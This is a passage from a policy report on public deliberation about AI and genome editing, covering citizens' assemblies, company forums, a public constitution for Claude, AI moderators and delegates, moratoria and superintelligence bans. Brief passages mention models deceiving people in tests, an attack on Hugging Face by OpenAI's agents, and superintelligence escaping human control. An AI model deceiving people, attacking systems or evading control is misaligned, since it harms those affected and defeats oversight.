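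Participants rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and on average they viewed AI more favourably at the end. There was no control group, so nobody can tell how much of this change came from the discussion. The main lecturer also worked at the centre, which organised and helped fund the assembly. He may have been fair, but an assembly on a disputed technology is less at risk of bias with several lecturers from different institutions.

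### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to influence AI, runs online consultations called Global Dialogues. In the ninth round, 1,103 people in 69 countries answered questions about AI and democracy and voted on ideas that other participants had written.

When asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, 49.7% of respondents wanted an AI to help them understand the issues while they decided. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them, and 8.4% wanted another person to do so. Even if AI decides more accurately than people, 65.8% said it should never set the rules everyone lives under. But 36.6% thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives, so some people who oppose AI rule also have a low opinion of politicians.

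The organisation warns that this is not a nationally representative poll. It recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays them to take part in studies, and 67% were under 35. Participants needed reliable internet access and tended to live in cities. The figures are therefore weak evidence of what older villagers in any of the 69 countries think, or of what most people in the world would accept. They are more useful for identifying the reasons people give, which other researchers can test on more representative samples.

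### What companies have asked

In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India deliberated on AI agents that carry out tasks for a user, such as booking a trip. Stanford ran this Industry-Wide Forum with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Outside groups, including the Collective Intelligence Project, checked the briefing material for balance.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants liked agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to risky uses if agents had safeguards, such as asking for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that people consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Neither report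 gives percentages for these findings, so "participants favoured" could mean a narrow majority or nearly everyone.

The lab announced another forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of topics. A seminar notice on the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Information Technology* page describes a "2026 Industry-wide Forum" as recently completed, but it links to the November 2025 findings, which are not a second set of results.

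Meta had already held several forums with Stanford. Their 2023 forum on chatbots had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and a control group in each country. Participants considered whether chatbots should seem human, whether they should use a person's past conversations, and whether users should be able to have romantic relationships with them. Afterwards, participants saw AI's impact more positively, especially those who had known little about it. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla et al., 2024) also found that the views of people who used AI and people who didn't had moved closer together.

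A later Meta forum on AI agents included a control group of about 1,000 people. Participants valued transparency and consent, and used AI more afterwards, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. In another forum, 300 Americans and 250 Indians discussed wearable AI devices, such as glasses that record what the wearer sees. Both groups wanted control over when a device collects data. Americans preferred to let individuals decide how to use the devices in public, while Indians slightly preferred government rules.

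People tended to think better of AI after the chatbot forum, the Swiss assembly and the poll on government uses. Learning about a technology may calm unjustified fears, but all three dealt with practical uses whose benefits are easy to picture. Knowing how an algorithm sorts parole applications tells someone almost nothing about whether people could control a superintelligence, so deliberations on superintelligence might not produce the same shift.

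### A constitution written by about 1,000 Americans

A constitution, in the AI industry, is a list of written principles that a company uses to train a model. During training, the model compares possible answers and learns to prefer those that fit the principles better. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what the principles should be:

1. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each.
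2. The organisers removed duplicates and statements without broad support, then rewrote the rest as principles. People disagreed, for example, over whether an AI should put individual liberty or the common good first, so neither view went in.
3. Anthropic trained one small Claude model on the public's constitution and another on its own.

About half the ideas in the public's constitution matched Anthropic's. The public put more weight on impartial information and on accessibility for disabled people. Models trained on the two constitutions did equally well in tests of mathematics and language, and people who talked to them found them about equally helpful and harmless. On a standard test of social bias, the public's model was less biased in all nine categories, including disability and age.

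The experiment showed that a company can turn public opinion into training material without making the model less capable. It showed less about deliberation, because participants heard no witnesses and did not talk to each other. Anthropic also controlled the later steps, including rewriting statements as principles, which can change their meaning.

In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) tested a process that gave the public more chances to respond. Software looked for points that people with different views agreed on, and OpenAI's GPT-4 turned them into draft guidelines for AI assistants. Experts and members of the public then revised the draft before a final vote.

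Companies have since made modest use of such methods. In March 2024, Anthropic took a principle on disability rights from the 2023 experiment and added it to Claude's constitution. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in different countries about its rules for model behaviour and adopted some of the changes they suggested. But Anthropic's staff wrote most of the much longer constitution the company published in January 2026. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, June 2026) found that no formal democratic oversight had shaped that constitution.

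### Which question each exercise asked

| Exercise | How AI should behave | How to regulate or use AI | Whether to build superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's national poll, 2025 | no | yes | no |
| Poll on AI in government | no | yes | no |
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | partly | yes | no |
| Global Dialogues, round 9 | partly | yes | no |
| Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 | yes | partly | no |
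| Meta's forums on chatbots and agents | yes | no | no |
| Meta's forum on wearable devices | yes | partly | no |
| Public constitution for Claude, 2023 | yes | no | no |
| Konya and colleagues, 2023 | yes | no | no |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | yes | no | no |

The Swiss members, whose agenda was the closest to open, could have raised the last question but didn't. Pollsters have asked it, but respondents to the 2025 Bryson Gillette survey had read only a short description of superhuman AI and had not discussed it with anyone.

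The Program for Public Consultation's survey *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that large majorities of both American parties favoured a treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs. Nationally, 80% wanted a new federal agency for AI. A person could support the treaty hoping it would stop superintelligence, or hoping it would make superintelligence safe enough to build. A deliberating group would have to discuss which of these it wanted.

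### Adjusting the machine or refusing it

Critics object that these exercises let people adjust AI systems but not reject them. Meta's guiding questions for the 2025 forum were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. A participant who thought companies should not build agents at all could vote for more safeguards, but neither question was about whether to build them. Much of the publicity was about building trust, which treats distrust as a problem for the company to solve, even though distrust may be justified.

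The exercises can still help a company politically, because it can tell legislators that it consulted the public, and few legislators will ask what the public was free to reject. The newsletter *Obsolete* similarly criticized companies that consult people only on how their AI systems behave.

Organisers can reply that a company can only act on questions within its power. Meta can change its agent within weeks if participants want it to ask before spending money, but if they want nobody to build superintelligence, Meta could stop only its own work. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* points out that companies are already deploying agents and so deciding how much freedom to give them. Waiting for a debate on whether to build superintelligence would leave those decisions entirely to the companies. Some of the smaller questions also let participants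 reject a use of AI outright, as when Meta asked whether chatbots should be available for romance.

This reply justifies asking about behaviour, but it doesn't explain why a company that has already assembled 500 informed people couldn't ask them one more question and pass the answer on to governments. Companies have an obvious reason not to ask, since a "no" would embarrass them. Forum organisers seem to recognise the limits of relying on goodwill. One of them writes in Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* that "voluntary experiments aren't enough", and the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* argues that AI companies should not be the only ones to decide how agents develop.

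A legislature or an independent foundation is therefore better suited to host a deliberation on whether to build superintelligence. The Swiss case suggests that the host would have to ask participants this question directly and call witnesses on it, because participants who choose their own topics may turn to problems closer to their daily lives.

### Five designs for a global deliberation

In 2024, the British campaign group Connected by Data and the Iswe Foundation, which promotes global citizens' assemblies, published an options paper on involving citizens worldwide in decisions about AI. It describes five designs:

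- citizens review the results of international AI summits and scientific reports
- an independent global assembly on AI
- many local dialogues on shared questions, with organisers combining the results
- an online process that uses technology to gather and compare the views of large numbers of people
- questions about AI within deliberations on other subjects

The designs differ in who sets the agenda. Citizens who review a summit reach the officials who attended it, but governments have already chosen the subject. An independent assembly could ask whether anyone should build superintelligence, but no government would have promised to listen. Local dialogues can include people who don't speak a major language or cannot travel, but their results are hard to combine when people in one village answer "no" and those in another answer "not yet". Adding a day on AI to an assembly about work or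 health is the cheapest option, but a day is probably too short for a question as unfamiliar as superintelligence.

### A council to choose constitutions

Frazier proposes a permanent US body called the People's AI Constitution Council. Its 100 randomly selected members would serve for two years, after three months of training. They would select three constitutions rather than write any themselves. The candidates would come from AI companies, universities, non-profits and any member of the public who collected 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, would analyse the candidates and could reconvene the council if AI changed so much that a constitution no longer worked.

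Companies could ignore the council, but the federal government would buy only models that followed one of the three constitutions. Frazier expects few companies to give up government contracts and thinks other large customers would come to prefer the same models.

The proposal gives ordinary people more power than any exercise held so far, and the long training addresses the complaint that lay people know too little. Choosing three constitutions leaves room for disagreement, but the results would depend heavily on the voting rule. If each member voted for one constitution and the top three won, 26 members could guarantee their favourite a place even if the other 74 detested it. If each winner needed a majority, the council might pick three bland documents that hardly differed.

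Randomly chosen councillors would also face Cristina Lafont's objection that other citizens have no reason to defer to them. Experts from government and industry would prepare the councillors' training, so companies would help teach the people who judge their work. Most importantly, the council would deal with how AI behaves. It could seriously restrict companies that want government contracts by rejecting every constitution that lets a model help design its successor, but it could not stop a company from building superintelligence for someone other than the government.

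### AI as moderator

Moderators are one of the main costs of a large deliberation. In 2004, Fishkin and the law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a "Deliberation Day", when a whole country would discuss its choices in small groups before an election. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* notes that organising this face to face would be a massive task and probably need a law, and argues that automated moderators make mass participation more realistic. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine uses group members' opinions to draft a statement they might all accept. Participants often preferred its drafts to those of human mediators.

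AI moderation may also change who takes part. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) found that people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, which they call an "AI penalty". They warn of a new divide between people who are comfortable with AI and people who are not. This would matter more in a debate on superintelligence than in one on traffic, because many of the people most inclined to oppose superintelligence could stay away.

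A conversation with an AI is also a poor substitute for a group discussion. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six AI models about either the proposals from the four deliberative polls or an unrelated topic. On average, opinions on the proposals moved in similar directions to those in the original polls. But the gap between Democrats and Republicans did not shrink, perhaps because participants did not have to listen to anyone from the other party.

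### AI as delegate

An AI delegate speaks in a person's place. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 people try three ways to divide a budget among AI safety priorities. In the first, the person joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people. In the second, an agent interviewed the person and then argued on their behalf. In the third, a single AI interviewed the person and wrote the policy alone.

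Most people preferred to speak for themselves. On average, the delegate closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. But participants didn't meet other people even in the direct discussion, so the study can't show how a delegate compares with a real assembly.

AI delegates do not represent everyone equally well. In a separate test with simulated people, a delegate got a result closer to its client's wishes when the client told it to write longer messages or cooperate less. Delegates running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those running on four other models. Someone with a better model or pushier instructions would therefore get more of the budget, which a human chair would try to prevent.

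The interview is probably essential. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) tested AI stand-ins given profiles of real survey respondents. Their answers differed from the human results by 12 percentage points on average, and by 16 for Republicans. An assembly of such stand-ins would misrepresent some groups more than others, and no member could correct the errors.

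### When AI helps people judge AI

All eight researchers on the delegate study worked at Google DeepMind, and a Google model wrote the budgets on AI safety. Nothing suggests that they biased the results, and they recommend using delegates to amplify human input, not replace it. Still, a company that develops AI was testing whether AI could represent the public's views on the dangers of AI. If such a system consistently left one concern out of its drafts, participants might never notice, because they would see only a fluent summary that seemed fair.

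The experiment by Hewitt and colleagues had the same conflict of interest on a smaller scale. In six of its twelve topics, people asked a chatbot about chatbots, including how human they should be. Their answers on those topics moved by an average of 1.30 points out of 10, compared with 0.94 on ordinary political issues. People probably have weaker opinions about chatbots than about taxes, which would explain the difference, but weaker opinions are also easier for an interested party to change.

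The Swiss members deliberated without AI, which avoids the problem but makes it harder to include thousands of people. Organisers of a larger exercise could randomly assign half the groups to human moderators and half to AI, then compare the conclusions and the objections that reached the final text.

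## Whether deliberation comes in time and changes decisions

The juries, assemblies and forums held so far on genome editing and AI could only advise. Advice can affect a technology if it comes while people can still change their decisions and if someone with power has a reason to act on it.

### Steering a technology before anyone knows what it does

The British scholar David Collingridge described the problem of timing, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a society can steer it easily but cannot foresee its effects. Once the effects are clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing course is slow and expensive.

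Oil companies, for example, began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s. Some doctors objected at once but could not prove how much harm small doses would do. Half a century later, researchers had strong evidence that lead from exhausts damaged children's brains, but by then manufacturers had designed engines and refineries around leaded petrol. The last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021.

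Collingridge thought some control was still possible. He advised societies to prefer technologies whose mistakes are quick to detect and easy to correct, and to keep alternatives available. An assembly that followed this advice could ask how soon anyone would notice that a technology was doing harm and how hard it would then be to stop, without having to predict the future.

Problems with embryo selection would take a long time to notice, but the practice would be fairly easy to stop. The first child known to have come from an embryo chosen with polygenic scores was born in 2020, so nobody can compare such predictions with how the children turn out as adults until about 2040. A legislature could still end the trade by regulating clinics, and few people outside the industry would be worse off. Ending it will become harder as more families use the service.

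Heritable editing is at an earlier stage. Only three edited children are publicly known, all from He Jiankui's experiment. A citizens' jury on the subject comes in time, but it has little evidence about how editing affects people.

Superintelligence presents the disadvantages of both of Collingridge's stages at once. Its effects are unknown because nobody has observed one, yet the industry trying to build it is already entrenched. In *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a press release reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, two members of Congress put the companies' investment at hundreds of billions of dollars. Collingridge's advice to correct mistakes may not help if the first serious mistake is a permanent loss of control. People who expect this want a decision before the evidence exists, while those who doubt that a superintelligence could escape control have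 much less reason to depart from the usual method of building, watching and correcting.

### Assemblies before Irish referendums

Ireland has the best-known cases of deliberation that led to a change in the law. In 2013 its Constitutional Convention, made up of 66 citizens chosen by lot, 33 politicians and a chair, voted by 79% to recommend allowing same-sex marriage. In 2015, 62% of voters approved it in a referendum.

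A Citizens' Assembly of 99 people and a judge then considered abortion, which the constitution prohibited in almost all cases. It met over five weekends from November 2016, and 64% of voting members wanted abortion to be lawful for any reason, at least in early pregnancy. This went further than most politicians had expected. A parliamentary committee studied the recommendations and proposed a 12-week limit for such abortions. In May 2018, 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban, and the new abortion service began in January 2019, just over two years after the assembly started considering the issue.

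The assembly's effect is harder to establish. Irish opinion had been moving for decades, and in the broadcaster RTÉ's exit poll about three-quarters of voters said they had made up their minds long before. The assembly probably influenced politicians more than voters. Politicians learned that ordinary people would accept a fairly liberal law after hearing both sides, and could propose one at less risk.

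Irish voters do not always approve changes that an assembly has called for. In March 2024, after a later assembly had called for changes on family and care, 68% of voters rejected the family amendment and 74% rejected the care amendment. The government had weakened the assembly's proposal on care, so voters were not judging exactly what its members had recommended.

Parliament had set up these assemblies, and the constitution required a referendum to change the law. Both features helped, because politicians had to respond to a body they had created, and the referendum answered the complaint that a hundred people had no authority over everyone else. Where the government controls the next step alone, it can choose which recommendations to adopt. The 150 members of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate made 149 proposals in 2020, after President Macron had promised to pass them on without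 a filter. His government dropped or diluted many of them. When the members met again in 2021 to grade its response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

### GM Nation, 2003

When Britain's government had to decide whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops, it paid for a national debate in the summer of 2003 called GM Nation?, which was open to anyone. People held more than 600 meetings and returned about 37,000 questionnaires. More than half of those who replied said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain.

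Participants had volunteered, so critics said that the debate had mostly attracted people who already opposed GM food. Afterwards, a team of academic evaluators surveyed a representative sample of 1,363 people and found that only about a third opposed GM food outright. Many were undecided or saw both risks and benefits.

The organisers had foreseen the problem and recruited 77 people with no strong involvement in the subject, who met twice in ten small groups. Between meetings they read about GM crops and talked to friends. They became more willing to accept that some uses, such as medicines, might be beneficial, but also more worried about the risks. After the recent deliberations on AI, by contrast, people tended to view the technology more favourably.

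The timing was also poor. American farmers had been growing GM crops since 1996, and the results of the British government's field trials came out in October 2003, three months after the public debate closed. Participants therefore had to judge the crops without the evidence ministers would rely on.

In March 2004 the government rejected a general ban on GM crops and said it would judge each crop separately. It approved one type of maize, subject to conditions. The manufacturer, Bayer, withdrew the maize within weeks because the conditions made it uneconomic. Opponents of GM crops got much of what they wanted. But supermarkets had already removed GM ingredients in the late 1990s, so there might have been little market for the maize even without a debate.

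### What followed the genome editing juries

The British jury of 2022 asked the government to consider allowing embryo editing for serious disease. Implanting an edited embryo remains illegal in Britain. The organisers had not expected an official reply, because no regulator or parliamentary body had commissioned the jury. *What's the use of the UK Citizens jury on human embryo editing?*, a student essay by a campaigner against editing, reports that a briefing the organisers had promised policymakers was still unavailable in 2024.

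An opportunity to use the jury's work came in 2023, when Britain's fertility regulator consulted on reforming the law. It then proposed to "future-proof" the law so that some later changes would not need full parliamentary scrutiny. According to the essay, 80% of the members of the public who replied to the consultation disagreed. Like the GM Nation participants, they chose to take part, so the figure does not measure national opinion. Quicker rule-making would help regulators respond to new techniques, but it would also remove a stage at which objectors can make MPs listen.

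In Australia, the University of Canberra's *Enhancing Public Voice Through Deliberative Engagement* says two government agencies welcomed the 2021 jury's report. It mentions no change in law or policy, and making heritable changes to an embryo's genome is still a crime there. Because the organisers have an interest in reporting influence, the lack of any such example suggests the jury had little.

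Australia did legalise a related technique, mitochondrial donation, in 2022. To prevent certain severe diseases, doctors replace the small part of an egg's or embryo's genetic material that is inherited separately from the main genome. The government had asked its medical research council for advice, and the council's consultation included a citizens' panel. The panel may not have changed any votes, but unlike the jury, it addressed a decision that ministers already intended to make.

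### Moratoria as a way to buy time

A moratorium is an agreed halt to a line of work, for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. It partly avoids the Collingridge dilemma by holding a technology at the stage when people can still steer it. This helps only if people use the time to learn and deliberate.

The table compares two calls on heritable editing with two bills from 2026 that would prohibit superintelligence. The British bill's terms come from ControlAI's draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which may differ from the version before Parliament. The American bill's terms come from *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar.

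| Proposal | What would stop | What would end the halt | Status in late 2026 | Role for public deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander and others, 2019 | Pregnancies with edited embryos | A fixed period, perhaps five years; then each country decides use by use | Never formally adopted | Consultation and broad societal consensus before any use |
| Cell and gene therapy bodies, 2025 | Heritable editing of human beings | Ten years, to 2035 | An appeal without legal force | No procedure |
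| British bill | Building or running superintelligence; automated AI research | Nothing | Introduced; government opposed | None |
| US bill | Superintelligence, permanently; advanced AI, temporarily | Nothing for the ban; federal safety rules for the pause | In committee | None |

### Two calls to halt heritable editing

In March 2019, four months after He Jiankui announced his edited babies, the geneticist Eric Lander and 17 colleagues from seven countries published *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* in *Nature*. The colleagues included Emmanuelle Charpentier, a co-inventor of the CRISPR editing method, and Paul Berg, who had led the call for caution before the Asilomar conference.

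After the fixed period, a country that wanted to allow a particular use would give public notice and discuss it with other countries for perhaps two years. It would then have to find that the use was medically and ethically justified and that its own society broadly agreed, both on whether to allow editing at all and on that use. National authorities would judge whether there was broad agreement, which under the article's definition meant neither unanimity nor a simple majority. Laboratory research could continue throughout, so scientists would know more about the risks by the time the public was asked.

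David Baltimore, a biologist who had chaired the international summits on gene editing, disliked the word "moratorium". He thought it would fix in people's minds what scientists should not do and for how long, when flexibility was needed. The proposed moratorium largely avoids this problem because it ends unless countries renew it. But nobody was there to carry it out, and by 2024, when its five years would have ended, no country had organised the consultation it described.

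In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing. They argued that it is unsafe and will probably remain so for at least that long. Their members know the science well, but they also develop treatments that alter patients' own cells, which gives them a commercial reason to fear a scandal over edited babies. The deadline is based on safety and leaves open who would decide in 2035 if the technique were safe but unpopular.

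The American ban on pregnancies with edited embryos works rather like a renewable moratorium, because Congress has passed it each year since 2015 as a clause in the Food and Drug Administration's budget. In 2019 a House subcommittee removed the clause, and the full committee restored it within weeks. The annual vote lets legislators reconsider the ban regularly, but the clause is part of a huge budget bill, and nobody convenes citizens to discuss it first.

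### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the British bill on 8 September 2026 under a procedure that lets a backbencher propose a new law in a short speech. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill, and that Parliament set its next stage for 13 November. Bills of this kind very rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains.

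The draft, written by the campaign group ControlAI, defines superintelligence as any AI that could seriously damage national security because it can overpower or evade the government, armed forces, police or intelligence services. Because the definition depends on what a system could do, even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would seem to be illegal. Individuals who deliberately or recklessly helped to build one could go to prison for life, and companies could lose 10% of their worldwide turnover. Good intentions and voluntary safety measures would be no defence.

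The draft also bans automated AI research and requires developers to take precautions against improving abilities such as hacking and manipulation. It would require the home secretary to seek a worldwide ban. The heads of several AI companies favour slower development, but ControlAI's founder, Miotti, argues that this would do nothing to remove the threat of extinction.

*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government is considering narrower measures against threats to national security. Around the end of November, Burnham proposed an international "Manchester Compact" for the G20 summit that Britain will host in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four aims, none of which is a ban: human control, reporting of risks and incidents, independent assessment and public benefit.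 A citizens' assembly convened early in 2027 could still report before the summit.

### The American bill

The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026 would pause advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Offenders could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

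The bill's scope depends heavily on its definitions. The sponsors' summary covers AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, while their press release refers to AI that "exceeds" people in "most domains". Only the summary's wording would ban AI that matches people without exceeding them. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also bans AI with certain precursor characteristics, including the capacity to deceive humans. Some existing models have deceived people in tests, so a strict reading might ban them too.

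The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Congress with Republican majorities, though some employees of AI companies endorsed it. Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers in November. The bill will still lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, and any successor would need two-thirds of each chamber to overcome a veto from President Trump.

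When Sanders announced the plan, he said that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine that future" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The published summaries describe a board of AI experts but no assembly, referendum or other way for the public to decide. People in other countries would depend on whatever treaties their governments signed.

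### A ban without an exit

Both bills leave out the conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence, which would lift a prohibition once the public wanted development and scientists agreed it was safe. A legislature can repeal any ban, so the sponsors can argue that the public could still end the ban democratically. Supporters of superintelligence would have to win a majority openly, which is more consent than anyone has sought so far. But a repeal vote could come at any time, without preparation. The bills could require an assembly to review the ban every five years and legislators to debate its report, without making the ban lapse automatically.

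Sanders's earlier bill, introduced in March 2026, would halt construction of new data centres only until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*, 2026). That condition puts pressure on legislators to act, but a weak law might satisfy it. Meanwhile, Landes reports that local voters passed about 33 of roughly 45 measures on data centres in November's elections, mostly because of electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Such votes can slow AI companies down even if no one has considered superintelligence.

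### How much time would a halt buy?

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint American and Chinese pause without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. These are rough guesses by researchers who favour a halt, but they show how short a unilateral pause might be. Ireland took just over two years to get from an assembly's first meeting on abortion to a working law, even though the assembly had already been set up. A global process would almost certainly take longer.

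Their own proposal would last as long as it took to make superintelligence safe, potentially decades. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the American bill's threshold, and require approval for those above 10²². Inspectors would monitor any large collection of AI chips. The researchers admit that the world would lose some benefits of AI, that the scheme creates some risk of authoritarian rule, and that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it.

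The halt would give the public plenty of time to deliberate but no part in the decision to end it. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would run the agreement, and the researchers want few parties to have a say in changes so that it can adapt quickly. That is sensible for adjusting a technical limit, but ending the halt would be a decision for everyone, and two governments could make it alone.

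### The long reflection

Some philosophers have imagined using such a halt for much more than safety research. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord divides humanity's future into three stages. People would first reduce the risk of extinction or permanent collapse to a very low level and keep it there. They would then spend a long time considering what kind of future is worth having, which he calls the long reflection, and would take steps they could not undo only after that. William MacAskill, who helped develop the idea, discusses it in *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

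A civilisation that fixed its values too early might repeat a moral error as serious as slavery across thousands of planets, for as long as it lasted. Little would be lost by waiting, in comparison, if the future is long enough. Ord estimates that each year of delay puts only about one part in five billion of the reachable universe out of range. The argument for waiting assumes that people are safe in the meantime and, unlike Bostrom's models of timing, gives great weight to people not yet born.

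Ord would have people go on with their lives, cure diseases and improve their societies, and hold back only from drastic and irreversible acts. He does not expect everyone to do philosophy all day or to agree in the end. Building a superintelligence that nobody could switch off would clearly be drastic and irreversible. A heritable change that spread through the whole population might be too, while the case for allowing embryo selection would be stronger.

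The economist Robin Hanson attacked the plan in *'Long Reflection' Is Crazy Bad Idea*, a 2021 blog post. He points out that irreversible change is normal. Millions of people make small choices about work, family and technology, and within a few decades these add up to changes that nobody could practically reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take far more control than preventing nuclear war, because it would mean policing ordinary innovation everywhere. Only a world government could do it, and Hanson expects such a government to stifle dissent and experiment. Its rulers might also never find the right moment to end the reflection.

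Defenders can reply that Hanson objects to a freeze on all lasting change, while they want to prevent only a few catastrophic steps. The authority needed depends on how many steps are on the list. Inspecting large collections of chips is intrusive, but doesn't require officials to supervise how people marry, worship or bring up children. Somebody has to decide what goes on the list, however, and Hanson's objection becomes much stronger if it grows to include every technology that might gradually alter human values.

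MacAskill doubts that a full long reflection will happen and instead recommends a world that keeps its options open, with free speech, free movement and many societies trying different ways of life. He recognises the paradox that people may have to lock in some institutions to stop anyone from locking in a single set of values. His proposal needs less central control than a full long reflection but gives less protection, because one society could build a superintelligence that ends the others' experiments.

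Neither version removes the fear that rulers will never let the reflection end. A treaty could limit this danger by prohibiting only a few named acts and requiring each member state to renew its consent periodically. But one impatient state might then leave.

### Before and after an emergency

A slow assembly may still be useful in a fast crisis if it does its work at other times. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, divides the work as follows:

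- Before anything goes wrong, an assembly says what society values and how much risk it will accept, and helps to set limits on emergency powers.
- When an incident happens, specialists find out what went wrong.
- Officials choose the response, within the limits.
- Afterwards, an assembly reviews whether the institutions acted legitimately.

Specialists handle diagnosis because it is urgent and technical, and because the details may be dangerous to share. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows how an assembly might handle the rest. It could not have met during the attack, but a year earlier it could have decided that officials may shut down a company's agents for a week without a court order and must then publish their reasons. Afterwards, it could have asked why OpenAI took as long as it did to notice the attack, and whether officials had misused their powers or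 failed to use them.

ControlAI's draft contains a power that would need such limits. The home secretary could order a developer to stop work for up to six months, even if it had broken no law, and could keep renewing the order while the danger persisted. Each renewal would require a written statement to Parliament. An assembly might want to limit the number of renewals or require MPs to vote on each one.

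Elected politicians may not want to give an assembly this role. Late in 2026, a House of Commons committee recommended that a new regulator be able to pause high-risk training. But the committee also thought that ministers, who answer to Parliament, must decide what risks society should accept, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. An assembly could still advise while ministers decide. Ministers who rejected the assembly's limits would then have to explain why, although the French convention's members found that a government can give its reasons and carry on.

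The assembly would also have to exist before the emergency. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a 2026 report that calls for a permanent, properly funded British assembly on AI. The proposal came from a one-day event with 99 participants, many from government, the health service, finance and universities, so it shows support among people who deal with AI policy more than among the public. A permanent body would save the months it takes to recruit and brief members. It could also revise its limits regularly, which would be necessary because limits written for chatbots in 2023 would have barely covered swarms of agents.

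Reviewers would need a legal right to see the evidence, because officials and companies would hold most of it. If people permanently lost control over a superintelligence, nobody could review that loss afterwards. An assembly that sets limits beforehand would therefore have to consider whether anyone may build a superintelligence.
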